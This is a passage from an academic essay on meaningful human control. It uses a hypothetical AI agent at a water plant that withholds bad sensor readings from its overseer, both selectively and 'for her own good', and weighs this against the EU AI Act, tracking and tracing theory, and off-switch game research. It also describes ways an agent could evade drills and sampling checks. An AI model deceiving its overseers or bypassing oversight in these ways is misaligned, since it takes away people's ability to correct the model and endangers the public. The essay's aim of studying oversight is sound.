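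In the selective report, the officer meets three of the four conditions. Her button works, she is alert and she wants the town to have safe water. She lacks epistemic access, so on this account her oversight was ineffective that night. The same is true in the honest gap. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions on their list, which include epistemic access, amount to moral responsibility. Someone who lacks knowledge would then not be responsible, but that conclusion needs qualifying when the person could have avoided their ignorance.

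Their practical advice assumes that the system isn't working against the overseer. They recommend, for example, a tool that preselects outputs for her to review so that she can concentrate on the doubtful ones. In a hiring system, it might leave candidates whose assessment was obviously fair out of her review. This is sensible when the selection is neutral. If the overseen system makes or can influence the selection, the same feature lets it control which of its mistakes she sees. Their suggestion that the overseer form her own view of a case before seeing the system's output is more robust. It reduces the influence of the machine's answer, but only if her view rests on evidence the machine did not select.

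### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed civil rule on oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, and the Act's list of these includes safety components in the water supply. The plant's agent would probably count as such a component, since a failure could endanger people's health. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

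The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the third, the provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to implement. A fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems, which is not relevant to the plant.

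The fourth paragraph lists what the measures must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues go through its five points, and the selective report gets past most of them:

- Point (a) concerns understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A tendency to hide bad readings is certainly a limitation. If the provider knows of it and keeps quiet, the officer can appeal to this point. If nobody has noticed it, she has to detect the anomaly herself, and she monitors the agent through the agent's own reports.
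- Point (b) concerns awareness of automation bias. The officer may be fully aware that people over-rely on machines. She looked at the reading and thought about it, and her awareness did not tell her that there was another one.
- Point (c) concerns interpreting the system's output correctly, which she did. The good reading meant what she took it to mean.
- Point (d) concerns the ability to disregard or override the output, and point (e) the ability to stop the system safely. She had both.

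Sterz and colleagues point out that the fourth paragraph mentions the system's output but never its input, although understanding the input can matter just as much. The reading that the officer never saw was an input, so a duty to give her access to it would have covered her case.

A court could still find a breach. Sterz and colleagues read the first paragraph of Article 14 as a minimum that the measures as a whole must reach, and oversight that fails whenever the news is bad hardly minimises risks to health. They also expect courts to need a definition of "effective", because the list mixes a concrete stop button with vague demands for understanding. If courts adopted the four conditions Sterz and colleagues propose, the officer's lack of epistemic access would count against the provider even though she could do nearly everything on the list. But Article 14 only requires measures that *enable*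 the overseer to understand, and a provider might argue that she could have asked for the raw data.

### Whether the ban on manipulation protects an overseer

Article 5 of the same Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that employs subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. That person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

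The words "a person" include an employee who oversees the system, though lawmakers probably had consumers and users in mind. The harm can fall on third parties, here the town that drinks the water, rather than on the officer. If she would have stopped the agent after seeing both tests, the selective report changed her decision by making her less informed. Most of the article therefore fits this case.

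The main obstacle to applying the ban is the word "purposefully", because if the agent learned in training to omit bad readings, no human chose the technique. But the article covers effects as well as aims, and under the Act's preamble nobody need have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a technique can also count as manipulative because it objectively aims to influence people, even when the system learned it in training. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on that reading the selective report could fall under the ban.

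The protective omission would more often fall outside Article 5. If the bad reading was very probably a sensor fault, harm was not reasonably likely when the officer decided, even though the agent withheld the same fact from her. Article 5 prohibits serious harm through manipulation but gives overseers no general right to undistorted information. It also penalises the companies that sell or use the system, so the officer's employer could be in breach for using an agent that misled her.

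### Opaque systems, over-trusted systems and systems that select

These rules mostly address opacity, where the human looks at the system but cannot understand it, and over-trust, where the human could find out more but doesn't look. The selective report is a different problem, because the officer looks and understands what she sees, but the agent has selected what she sees to win her approval.

| Text | What the human must know | Main problem addressed |
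|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure lawful use | Acting without information or by reflex |
| Roff and Moyes | Accurate information on outcome, technology and context | Opacity, and confidence that other systems may manage |
| Boardman and Butcher | Enough for an informed choice in time | Missing or late information |
| Directive 3000.09 | Enough for "appropriate" judgment | Unclear interfaces, failures, enemy action |
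| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and likely effects | Opacity and over-trust |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities, limitations and meaning of the output | Opacity and over-trust |
| Sterz and colleagues | Enough about the situation to reduce the risk | Any lack of knowledge, whatever its cause |

Only Roff and Moyes come close to describing a system that manages what its user believes, and they mention it as a factor in the user's confidence without proposing a rule against it. The AI Act has such a rule, but it is in Article 5, separate from the provisions on oversight. Explanations help with opacity and warnings help with over-trust, but they may not protect against manipulation. An overseer who receives both may grow more confident in a selective report, because she has read the explanation, heeded the warning and found nothing wrong.

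### The case for looking only at who decides

Some states at the weapons talks resisted any separate standard for what humans must know. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that each state should decide the forms of control for itself. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States argued that humanitarian law does not itself require human control, and that the United Kingdom replied that people must be able to make informed judgments to comply with that law.

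None of these states claimed that knowledge is irrelevant, but their reluctance suggests a simpler theory, in which control belongs to whoever holds the right to decide. This theory has much in its favour. A minister may sign an order after her officials have left out an awkward fact. The order is still hers, since subordinates must obey it and only she or her superiors can revoke it. If her ignorance cancelled her control, nobody who received an order could tell whether the minister or her officials were in charge, because the answer would depend on omissions that might come to light years later or never. Organisations need to know who is in charge while they are acting, and they can know this from who holds the right to decide.

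The theory is also easy to apply. An inspector can read the plant's rules, see that the officer has authority to refuse, and press the stop button to check that it works, but he cannot inspect what she understands. Words such as "sufficient" and "adequate" give him no threshold, and a strict threshold would condemn practices that almost everyone accepts. Horowitz and Scharre make a related point about weapons in Just Security, where they argue that a definition of control fails to capture what is new about autonomy if it rules out weapons that have been used without controversy for decades. Under the theory, deceiving a decision-maker is a serious wrong that the law should punish, but the law should not treat the decision-maker as having lost control.

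The first argument is right about authority. The deceived officer still holds the decision right, and the plant's staff should follow her instructions until someone with the power to overrule her does so. But this doesn't mean she controls the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager who knows little about the available projects accepts a better-informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. The manager then has formal authority and the subordinate has real authority. If "control" means formal authority, we need another word for the real authority the officer has lost.

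The fighter pilot has control without full awareness, and the officer could too. The complaint that knowledge is unattainable is a reasonable objection to requiring full awareness, but the officer does need information that the agent has not chosen for its effect on her approval.

This also makes the requirement easier to test than the decision-rights view allows, because an inspector can examine the reports instead of the officer's mind. Suppose engineers feed the agent 50 artificial good readings and 50 artificial bad ones, then count how many of each appear on her screen. If the agent reports selectively, fewer bad readings than good ones should appear. If all 50 bad readings appear, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the agent drops fewer than 6% of such readings, because an agent that dropped 6% would pass the test less than 5% of the time (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045).

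The calculation assumes that the agent treats artificial readings like real ones. An agent that recognises a drill can report all readings during it and go back to selecting which ones to report afterwards. A second line from the sensors to the officer that the agent cannot edit avoids this problem, and an inspector can check for it as easily as for a stop button. But a large plant may have thousands of sensors, in which case someone or something still has to choose which readings the officer sees first.

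## Whether a deceived overseer's decision meets the tracking and tracing conditions

A theory of control should explain which ways of choosing the officer's readings leave her in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have one of the most developed theories, which later writers have refined or disputed. They took its two conditions, tracking and tracing, from philosophical work on when people are responsible for what they do.

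### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism, the view that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, as long as she had the right kind of rational control over it. Some philosophers instead think people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. On the compatibilist view, handing part of a decision to a machine need not remove anyone's responsibility.

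The tracking and tracing conditions build on a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the control needed for responsibility "guidance control". A person has it when the process that leads to her action responds to reasons and is her own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead a person to recognise a strong reason to act, or not to act, and to follow it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that she ought to go out, but be unable to do so. Fischer and Ravizza consider how the process would work in other circumstances only to find out what it is like, so it doesn't matter whether she could bring those circumstances about.

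The process behind a decision is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for this, and her evidence must support these views. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the outcome because she knows how coins work. A victim of brainwashing, indoctrination or psychological manipulation lacks this ownership. Her decisions may respond to reasons perfectly well, but she has grounds for not regarding the process behind them as hers.

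The deceived officer is a hard case for this theory. Her reasoning is sound, and she would have weighed the bad reading if it had appeared on her screen. If the process that leads to her approval includes only her own thinking, she has guidance control over that approval.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machines people act through as part of the process. The process that led to the skipped filter stage then includes the agent's choice of readings, and in the selective report this choice keeps the officer from considering a strong reason to stop. She also hasn't taken responsibility for that part of the process, because she doesn't know it works this way, whereas the coin-tosser knows she is relying on a coin.

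### Whether her belief follows the facts

The tracking condition adapts the requirement that the process respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven work out its details using Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. In their example, a man is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the BBC switches to the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The man comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The man's belief that Federer is champion is true and well supported, but he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

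Nozick therefore also requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the facts, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

We can apply this to the officer's belief that the water is safe without the filter stage. If the bad reading was accurate, her belief is false and she fails. If the sensor was faulty and the water was safe, the result depends on whether she would still have believed it safe had it been unsafe. That depends on what the tests measure. Suppose the good reading measured cloudiness and the bad one measured a treatment chemical that leaves water clear. The relevant danger is then too much of the chemical, which the cloudiness test would have missed.

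| Variant | If the chemical had been in the water | Does her belief track the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent would still have reported the bad result as good | No |
| Selective report | The agent would still have shown only the good result | No |
| Protective omission | It depends on how the agent identified the fault | Sometimes |
| Honest gap | The broken connection would still have lost the reading | No |
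| Agreed filter | The officer's rule would still have removed the reading | No |

A decision fails this test whether a liar or a broken cable disconnects the officer's belief from the facts, so the test does not single out manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, because they also apply the test to ordinary errors. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, although nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

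In the protective omission, whether the officer's belief tracks the facts depends on why the agent dismissed the bad reading. If it did so because that sensor had given six false alarms in a month, it would also have dismissed a true alarm, so her belief does not track the facts. But suppose it dismissed the reading because the tank that supplies the chemical was still full. If the chemical had leaked into the water, the level in the tank would have dropped, and the agent, which is trying to protect the town, would have shown her the reading. Her belief that the water is safe then passes Nozick's test, even though the agent deceived her about the test results.

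So an officer can fail the test without being manipulated, and she can also pass it despite being deceived. To detect steering, we have to imagine that the same sensor gave a good result while the water stayed the same, and again ask whether that result would have reached her.

Nozick's other requirement, that the officer would believe the water safe if it were safe, helps explain the agreed filter. Before she set her rule, false alarms probably made her doubt water that was fine. The rule fixed this, but it also made her more likely to miss a real danger. No setting of the filter meets both requirements perfectly while the sensor is unreliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this by saying that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they don't say who should set it. The officer set it herself in the agreed filter, whereas the agent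 set it for her in the protective omission.

### Whether the agent follows the right reasons

Tracking requires the system both to keep the human's beliefs in line with the facts and to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons changed, the system's behaviour would have to change too.

"Reasons" is ambiguous here, as Veluwenkamp (2022) points out. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. He follows a standard view in describing it as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

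Several writers on meaningful human control have described tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. On that reading, the agent in the selective report case meets the tracking condition. The officer believed the water was safe, wanted to keep the supply running and approved the change, and the agent did what she wanted. This result is absurd because the agent had produced the belief it then acted on. Any system could meet the condition this way by first getting its overseer to want whatever it was going to do.

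Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must therefore mean tracking normative reasons. He observes that even a person under hypnosis acts on her own beliefs and desires, but she can no longer respond to the good reasons that apply to her. The same holds for the officer. A bad test result was a reason to check the water before skipping the filter stage, whether or not she knew about it. With the selective report, that result made no difference to what the plant did, so the tracking condition fails.

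If tracking means following the best reasons, a system could be said to track them better than the person in charge, even when it seems wrong for the system to overrule that person. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has good reason not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. The agent in the protective omission could also be said to track the best reasons better than the officer, since it prevented an unnecessary shutdown that the officer would have ordered because of a faulty sensor.

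Veluwenkamp raises a further difficulty about whose reasons the system tracks. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason applies to everyone. If safe water is a reason for the officer, it is equally a reason for the designer and the mayor, and no set of reasons belongs to her in particular. We then could not tell who controlled the agent from the fact that it followed good reasons. He considers three responses, including rejecting such moral theories and returning to motivating reasons. He finds it most plausible to use tracking only to specify how the system should behave, and to use tracing to identify the humans in control. That seems right for the plant, because the officer and an agent that deceives her may have exactly the same goal for the town.

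Sometimes the relevant reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, since a slight increase in a lawyer's pay would not make law the obvious choice. The officer may face a similar choice. With one good test and one bad one, a cautious officer could reasonably stop the plant and a bolder one could reasonably let it run.

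If the reasons leave the choice open, an agent that steers the officer towards approval doesn't go against the balance of reasons, and we have no clear ground to object under the tracking condition. But someone still has to make the choice, and the plant gave that job to the officer, so the agent has taken something from her. Kozlovski does not discuss deception, but one of his examples is similar. A system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, when it could reasonably have recommended either. If it explains this to the doctor by citing only A's age, she cannot justify the recommendation, because other facts favour B. Likewise, the officer who has seen only a single good reading cannot justify her approval.

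### Tracing the decision to someone who understands it

The tracing condition grew out of ownership and the related idea that responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of driving responsibly at that moment, but we can trace the crash to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast him with a driver whose tea someone secretly drugged. That driver's crash traces to the person who drugged the tea.

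The agreed filter resembles the drunk driver's case. The officer doesn't know about tonight's bad reading, but her ignorance results from a rule she knowingly set, at least if the rule really covers this reading. In the selective report case she is equally uninformed, but her ignorance doesn't result from her own decision, so she is like the driver who drank the drugged tea.

For automated systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to everyone involved in design and use. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. In one case they describe, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the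 commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

A plant could easily end up in this situation. Suppose the company that built the agent knows it tends to leave out bad readings but assumes the officer will check. The officer knows she is answerable for the water but thinks the agent reports everything. The understanding and the sense of responsibility then belong to different parties.

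The phrase "in the position to understand" weakens the condition. If engineers could have discovered the tendency by testing the agent, then perhaps somebody was in a position to understand it, even if nobody ran the tests. The weapons negotiators accepted a similarly weak standard when they required only that the matter "can be understood". For tracing to protect the officer, it should require that someone knows how the agent selects its reports, or at least has the job of finding out and the means to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this when they say designers should not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check a system. Checking is very difficult when the agent selects the evidence about itself.

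In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four more specific properties that engineers can design for. They consider each property necessary, though the four together may not be sufficient. One is explicit links between the system's actions and humans who know they are responsible for them. People who make morally significant decisions should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and investigators should later be able to work back from an outcome to the human decisions behind it.

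In the case of the selective report, both links may appear intact. The officer knew she was responsible, and the log shows that she approved the change at 9.40 p.m. But the log is misleading because it records human decisions and not the agent's omission. An investigator who uses it to trace the cause of the bad water will reach the officer and may stop there. To be useful in this case, the log must also record which readings the agent had when it made the request and which it displayed.

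Another of the four properties requires the humans and the AI to have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. This comes closer than Nozick's test to distinguishing the honest gap from manipulation. In the honest gap, the officer and the agent share the same wrong picture, since neither has the bad reading. In the selective report, their pictures differ because of the agent. But the agreed filter also leaves them with different pictures, so a mismatch doesn't prove manipulation. The requirement is also risky. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the AI to have a good model of the human, including her cognitive limits. A system needs such a model to cooperate with her, but an agent trying to win her approval would find it just as useful.

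Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. Ability includes getting the relevant information and having the skill and time to act on it. The officer has full authority to stop the plant but cannot find out that she has reason to, so her authority exceeds her ability. They give the example of a manager who signs off on an AI's hiring recommendations without taking a real part in the assessment. The officer did take a real part, but she still could not judge the risk.

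### An agent that deceives the officer for its designers

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always track its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, legislators or policy-makers. This makes sense because a self-driving car, for example, should follow society's traffic laws rather than its driver's interpretation of them. An agent that refused to help an officer poison the town would also still be under human control.

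A system may therefore satisfy both conditions while deceiving its overseer. Suppose the agent's designers want plants to keep running because each shutdown costs their customers money. They build the agent to leave out readings that might alarm an officer without good cause. The agent does what they intended, and if their priorities changed, they would change the agent. They understand how it works and accept that people may blame them for it. The system seems to track the reasons of some humans and to be traceable to them, even though it deceives the officer every week.

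The designers might also have bad motives. In another example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon meets both conditions, because it serves the commander's reasons and he is clearly culpable. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. So they cannot exclude the deceitful designers just because their deceit is wrong.

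Defenders of the tracking and tracing conditions could reply that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A system could then meet both and still not be under meaningful human control, perhaps because it deceived its overseer. But the theory would then need a further condition, which it doesn't include. None of its worked examples involves a system that manipulates its own overseer.

Their comparison between machines and manipulated people offers a better reply. They say that a system whose behaviour nobody understands and endorses resembles a person acting under manipulation or brainwashing, whose behaviour is "clearly responsive to *someone*'s reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". They apply this comparison to the whole system, but it also fits the officer whose agent was built to keep her approving. Her approval responds to the designers' reasons, and she would have decided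 differently if the designers had wanted her to. Even when a brainwashed man reliably carries out the brainwasher's plans, we would say that the brainwasher controls him, not that he controls himself.

The designers' argument therefore shows that *they* control the agent, not that the officer does. The theory was built to establish whether any human is in control and could answer for the outcome. To assess oversight, we need to know whether the person whose approval is supposed to check the system controls that approval, which they may not, even when another human controls the system.

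If the designers say that the final decision was the officer's, tracing fails, because they understand how the agent chose her evidence but no longer accept responsibility for the decision, while she accepts responsibility without that understanding. The same split arose between the programmers and the commanders. If the designers accept that the decision was effectively theirs, tracing may succeed, but they can no longer present her approval as an independent check. They might accept responsibility for the agent's general design and leave her responsible for tonight's decision. That division would be reasonable if she had seen the evidence, but her decision depended on a reading that their design kept from her.

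Tracing is even harder to satisfy if nobody intended the deception. An agent that learned in training to hide bad readings does not serve the purposes of its designers, who may have wanted complete reports and may not know that it hides them. The theory can therefore treat planned deception more favourably than accidental deception, because an identifiable human intended it. That makes some sense for assigning responsibility, but the officer is equally unable to control the outcome in both cases.

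### Limits set in advance

Some writers think this approach asks too much of machines. Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, arguing that commanders can keep meaningful control by deciding in advance where they may operate and what they may attack. He distinguishes systems that extend the user's will from those to which the user offloads it, and thinks a weapon with well-chosen limits can extend it.

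Wood objects to the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat. He sets the one in his office to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting there and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason. A smart thermostat that learns how warm he feels might even cool the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says that the thermostat is still under his control, and that if his colleague falls ill, he is at fault for forgetting about the visit.

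This shows that a device doesn't have to respond to every relevant moral reason itself. But in his example, the user can find out what he needs to know. Suppose instead that the display always reads 72, whatever the temperature, because people who see that number tend to leave the thermostat alone. The dial still works and the user chose the setting freely, but he isn't in control of the temperature, because he can't tell when to turn the dial. So a person who sets limits in advance has control only if she understands what the limits allow and can find out, then or later, whether the system keeps to them.

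The agreed filter differs from the selective report mainly because the officer set the filter's rule herself. The filter carries out her will as long as the agent applies it to the kind of reading she had in mind. She set no such rule for the selective report, and the omission there serves to change what she decides.

Wood assumes that the people who develop and deploy these systems act in good faith, which is fair for his purposes because he is asking whether responsible people can use such weapons permissibly. But their good faith does not guarantee that the system's reports are honest. Everyone at the plant and at the company that built the agent may want the officer to see all the readings, and the agent may still have learned to leave some out.

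### Whether the institution can stay in control

A more ambitious defence of control in such cases is that the institution controls the plant, and the officer is only one part of that institution. The plant also has engineers, inspectors, written procedures and a laboratory. On this view, a water company doesn't lose control when an agent misleads one officer, just as a hospital doesn't lose control of its patients' treatment when one nurse misreads a chart.

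Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this. They think a person can control something from a distance, and that her role in a system of duties affects what she controls. They discuss Mark Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control even if nobody supervises the attack itself. They object that following a procedure doesn't guarantee that commanders understand the weapon or feel responsible for what it does. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring the officer's approval at the plant doesn't make her, or anyone else, well informed.

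The institutional reply therefore works only if the institution has a source of information that the agent does not control. Adding more people who read the agent's report is much less useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reader independently overlooks a danger in the report on 20% of unsafe nights. Three readers would all overlook it on only 0.8% of unsafe nights (0.2³). If the agent leaves the danger out of its report on 10% of unsafe nights, all three miss it on those nights, and the overall rate rises to about 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008) and cannot fall below 10% however many readers are added.

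If a technician also takes a water sample without involving the agent, and that sample misses 20% of dangers too, the chance that everyone misses the danger falls to about 2.1%, a larger reduction than any number of additional signatures on the agent's report would give.

The calculation assumes that the sample is no more likely to fail on nights when the agent hides something than on other nights. If the agent has the technician's schedule, it may make its requests on nights when nobody takes a sample. The plant should choose sampling times that the agent can neither predict nor influence. The laboratory also has to send the result directly to a person, because if the agent summarizes it, the plant still has only one source of information.

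The institution's control also depends on when the result arrives. If it arrives at noon, the plant can restore the filter stage and warn the town, but people have already drunk the water. The institution can then shorten the problem but not prevent it. To prevent the harm, someone with the authority to stop the water must receive the result before the water leaves the plant. To satisfy the tracing condition, that person must also understand what the result means and know that acting on it is her job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes unclear who is responsible for it. An institution with good sensors can still fail in this way if the laboratory staff and the officer each assume that the other is watching.

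If a plant meets these requirements, the reply succeeds, because the institution can still detect unsafe water and respond to it even though the agent has taken control of the approval away from the officer. But many plants might not have a laboratory working overnight, and the officer there may be the only person making decisions until morning. If so, an agent that deceives her also deceives the institution.

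The managers might also know about the omission and approve, perhaps because they trust the agent more than the officer. In that case nobody has deceived the institution, and it may control the agent well through the managers. But they are then the real overseers of the change to the filter, and they should not tell the town or a regulator that the officer's approval is an independent safeguard.

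## When the AI deceives the overseer for the overseer's own good

In the protective omission, the agent hides a probable sensor fault from the officer because she would stop the plant over it. Neither she nor her managers asked the agent to do this, but it shares her aim of safe water without a needless stoppage.

Researchers study such cases with common-payoff models, in which the human and the AI receive the same payoff, so their interests cannot conflict. If the AI still has a reason to bypass the human or withhold information from her, that reason cannot be a selfish goal.

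Invented numbers make it easier to compare these models with the plant. Suppose the bad reading has a 90% chance of being a fault. Stopping the plant does 10 units of harm to the town, whether or not the water is dangerous. Skipping the filter stage does no harm if the reading is a fault and 50 units if it is real.

### Why a helpful robot would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot and the human both receive whatever the action is worth to her, or zero if it never happens. The robot is unsure what that value is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out that the human knows it, although she could not have written down all her preferences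 for the robot beforehand.

A rational human lets the action proceed only if it is good for her, so a robot that waits for her decision takes the action when it is good for her and not when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options. They also prove that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

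At the plant, the town loses 5 on average (0.1 × 50) if the agent skips the filter stage without asking, and 10 if the agent shuts itself down. If the agent could ask an officer who knew whether the reading was real, she would stop the plant only on the one night in ten when it was, and the average loss would be 1 (0.1 × 10). That is 4 less than the agent's best result acting alone.

The robot defers because it can learn from the human's choice. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would do at least as well by ignoring her. Real people's choices are informative, but imperfectly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what the human wants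 and as she makes more mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain and knows the human is irrational.

To see how accurate an overseer has to be, suppose the officer has a fixed chance *r* of choosing correctly, whether the reading is real or a fault. Asking her then costs 14 − 13*r* on average, which is less than 5 only if *r* is above 9/13, or about 69%. Below that, not asking is better for an agent whose only goal is to minimize the town's costs.

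The protective omission falls under the first option, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as any action that bypasses human oversight. They mention disabling the switch as one way to do this, and hiding the decisive reading is another. Although the agent states its plan and waits for an answer, as in the third option, it has chosen the display to get the officer's approval, so that approval gives it no information about whether the plan is good. The average loss is also the same as if it had acted alone.

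### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a perfectly helpful AI may then avoid asking a perfectly rational human.

In their File Deletion Game, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has. Not running the code pays 0. Running it pays both of them the following amounts:

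| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average payoff is +2, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

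Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Acting alone on legacy code helps because the code loses only 1 when it fails, and the human would have refused to run it on version 1.0, where it works.

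The trouble arises because the AI can't say which code it has. If it could tell her, she would run only matching code, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than either policy. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Partial improvements in what the human can see or what the AI can tell her do not reliably make the AI defer more. In a variant with three possible version numbers, when the human sees only the first digit, the best AI always asks her, for an average payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Allowing an AI to send one more kind of message can also make it defer less. Giving the officer better instruments would therefore not necessarily lead a helpful agent to consult her more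 often.

The AI in the File Deletion Game bypasses the human openly. She knows the rules, and in optimal play her choices suit the AI's policy. But Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from being asked by the AI. Giving her more information can lower the payoff for both, so the AI may have a reason to give her less.

### Hiding things in order to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this incentive in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They call an AI's action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but would have given the human more information. Hiding the bad reading fits this definition because displaying it would have affected the plant only through the officer's response.

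In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that she can trust the list and pick a version that works. Although the assistant shares her goal completely, it cannot do its best for her without interfering with what she sees.

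If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it would not need to alter the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has an unlimited, free channel to the human, there is always an optimal policy that does not interfere with her observations. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

They also distinguish a single interfering action from an interfering policy. Removing versions from a list, viewed as a single action, leaves the user with less information. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list. An assistant never needs an interfering policy to achieve the best result, provided that the human also plays her best response.

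For the same reason, Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception. A human who knows the AI's policy, like the officer who knew about the coarse test, is less certain than she might have been, but she is not misled. The officer in the protective omission does not know the policy, so this defence does not cover the agent. If she knew that the agent suppressed bad readings it thought were probably faulty, she would take a single good result to mean that there was either no bad reading or one the agent did not believe. She would then no longer be deceived, although knowing about the policy would not mean she had agreed to it.

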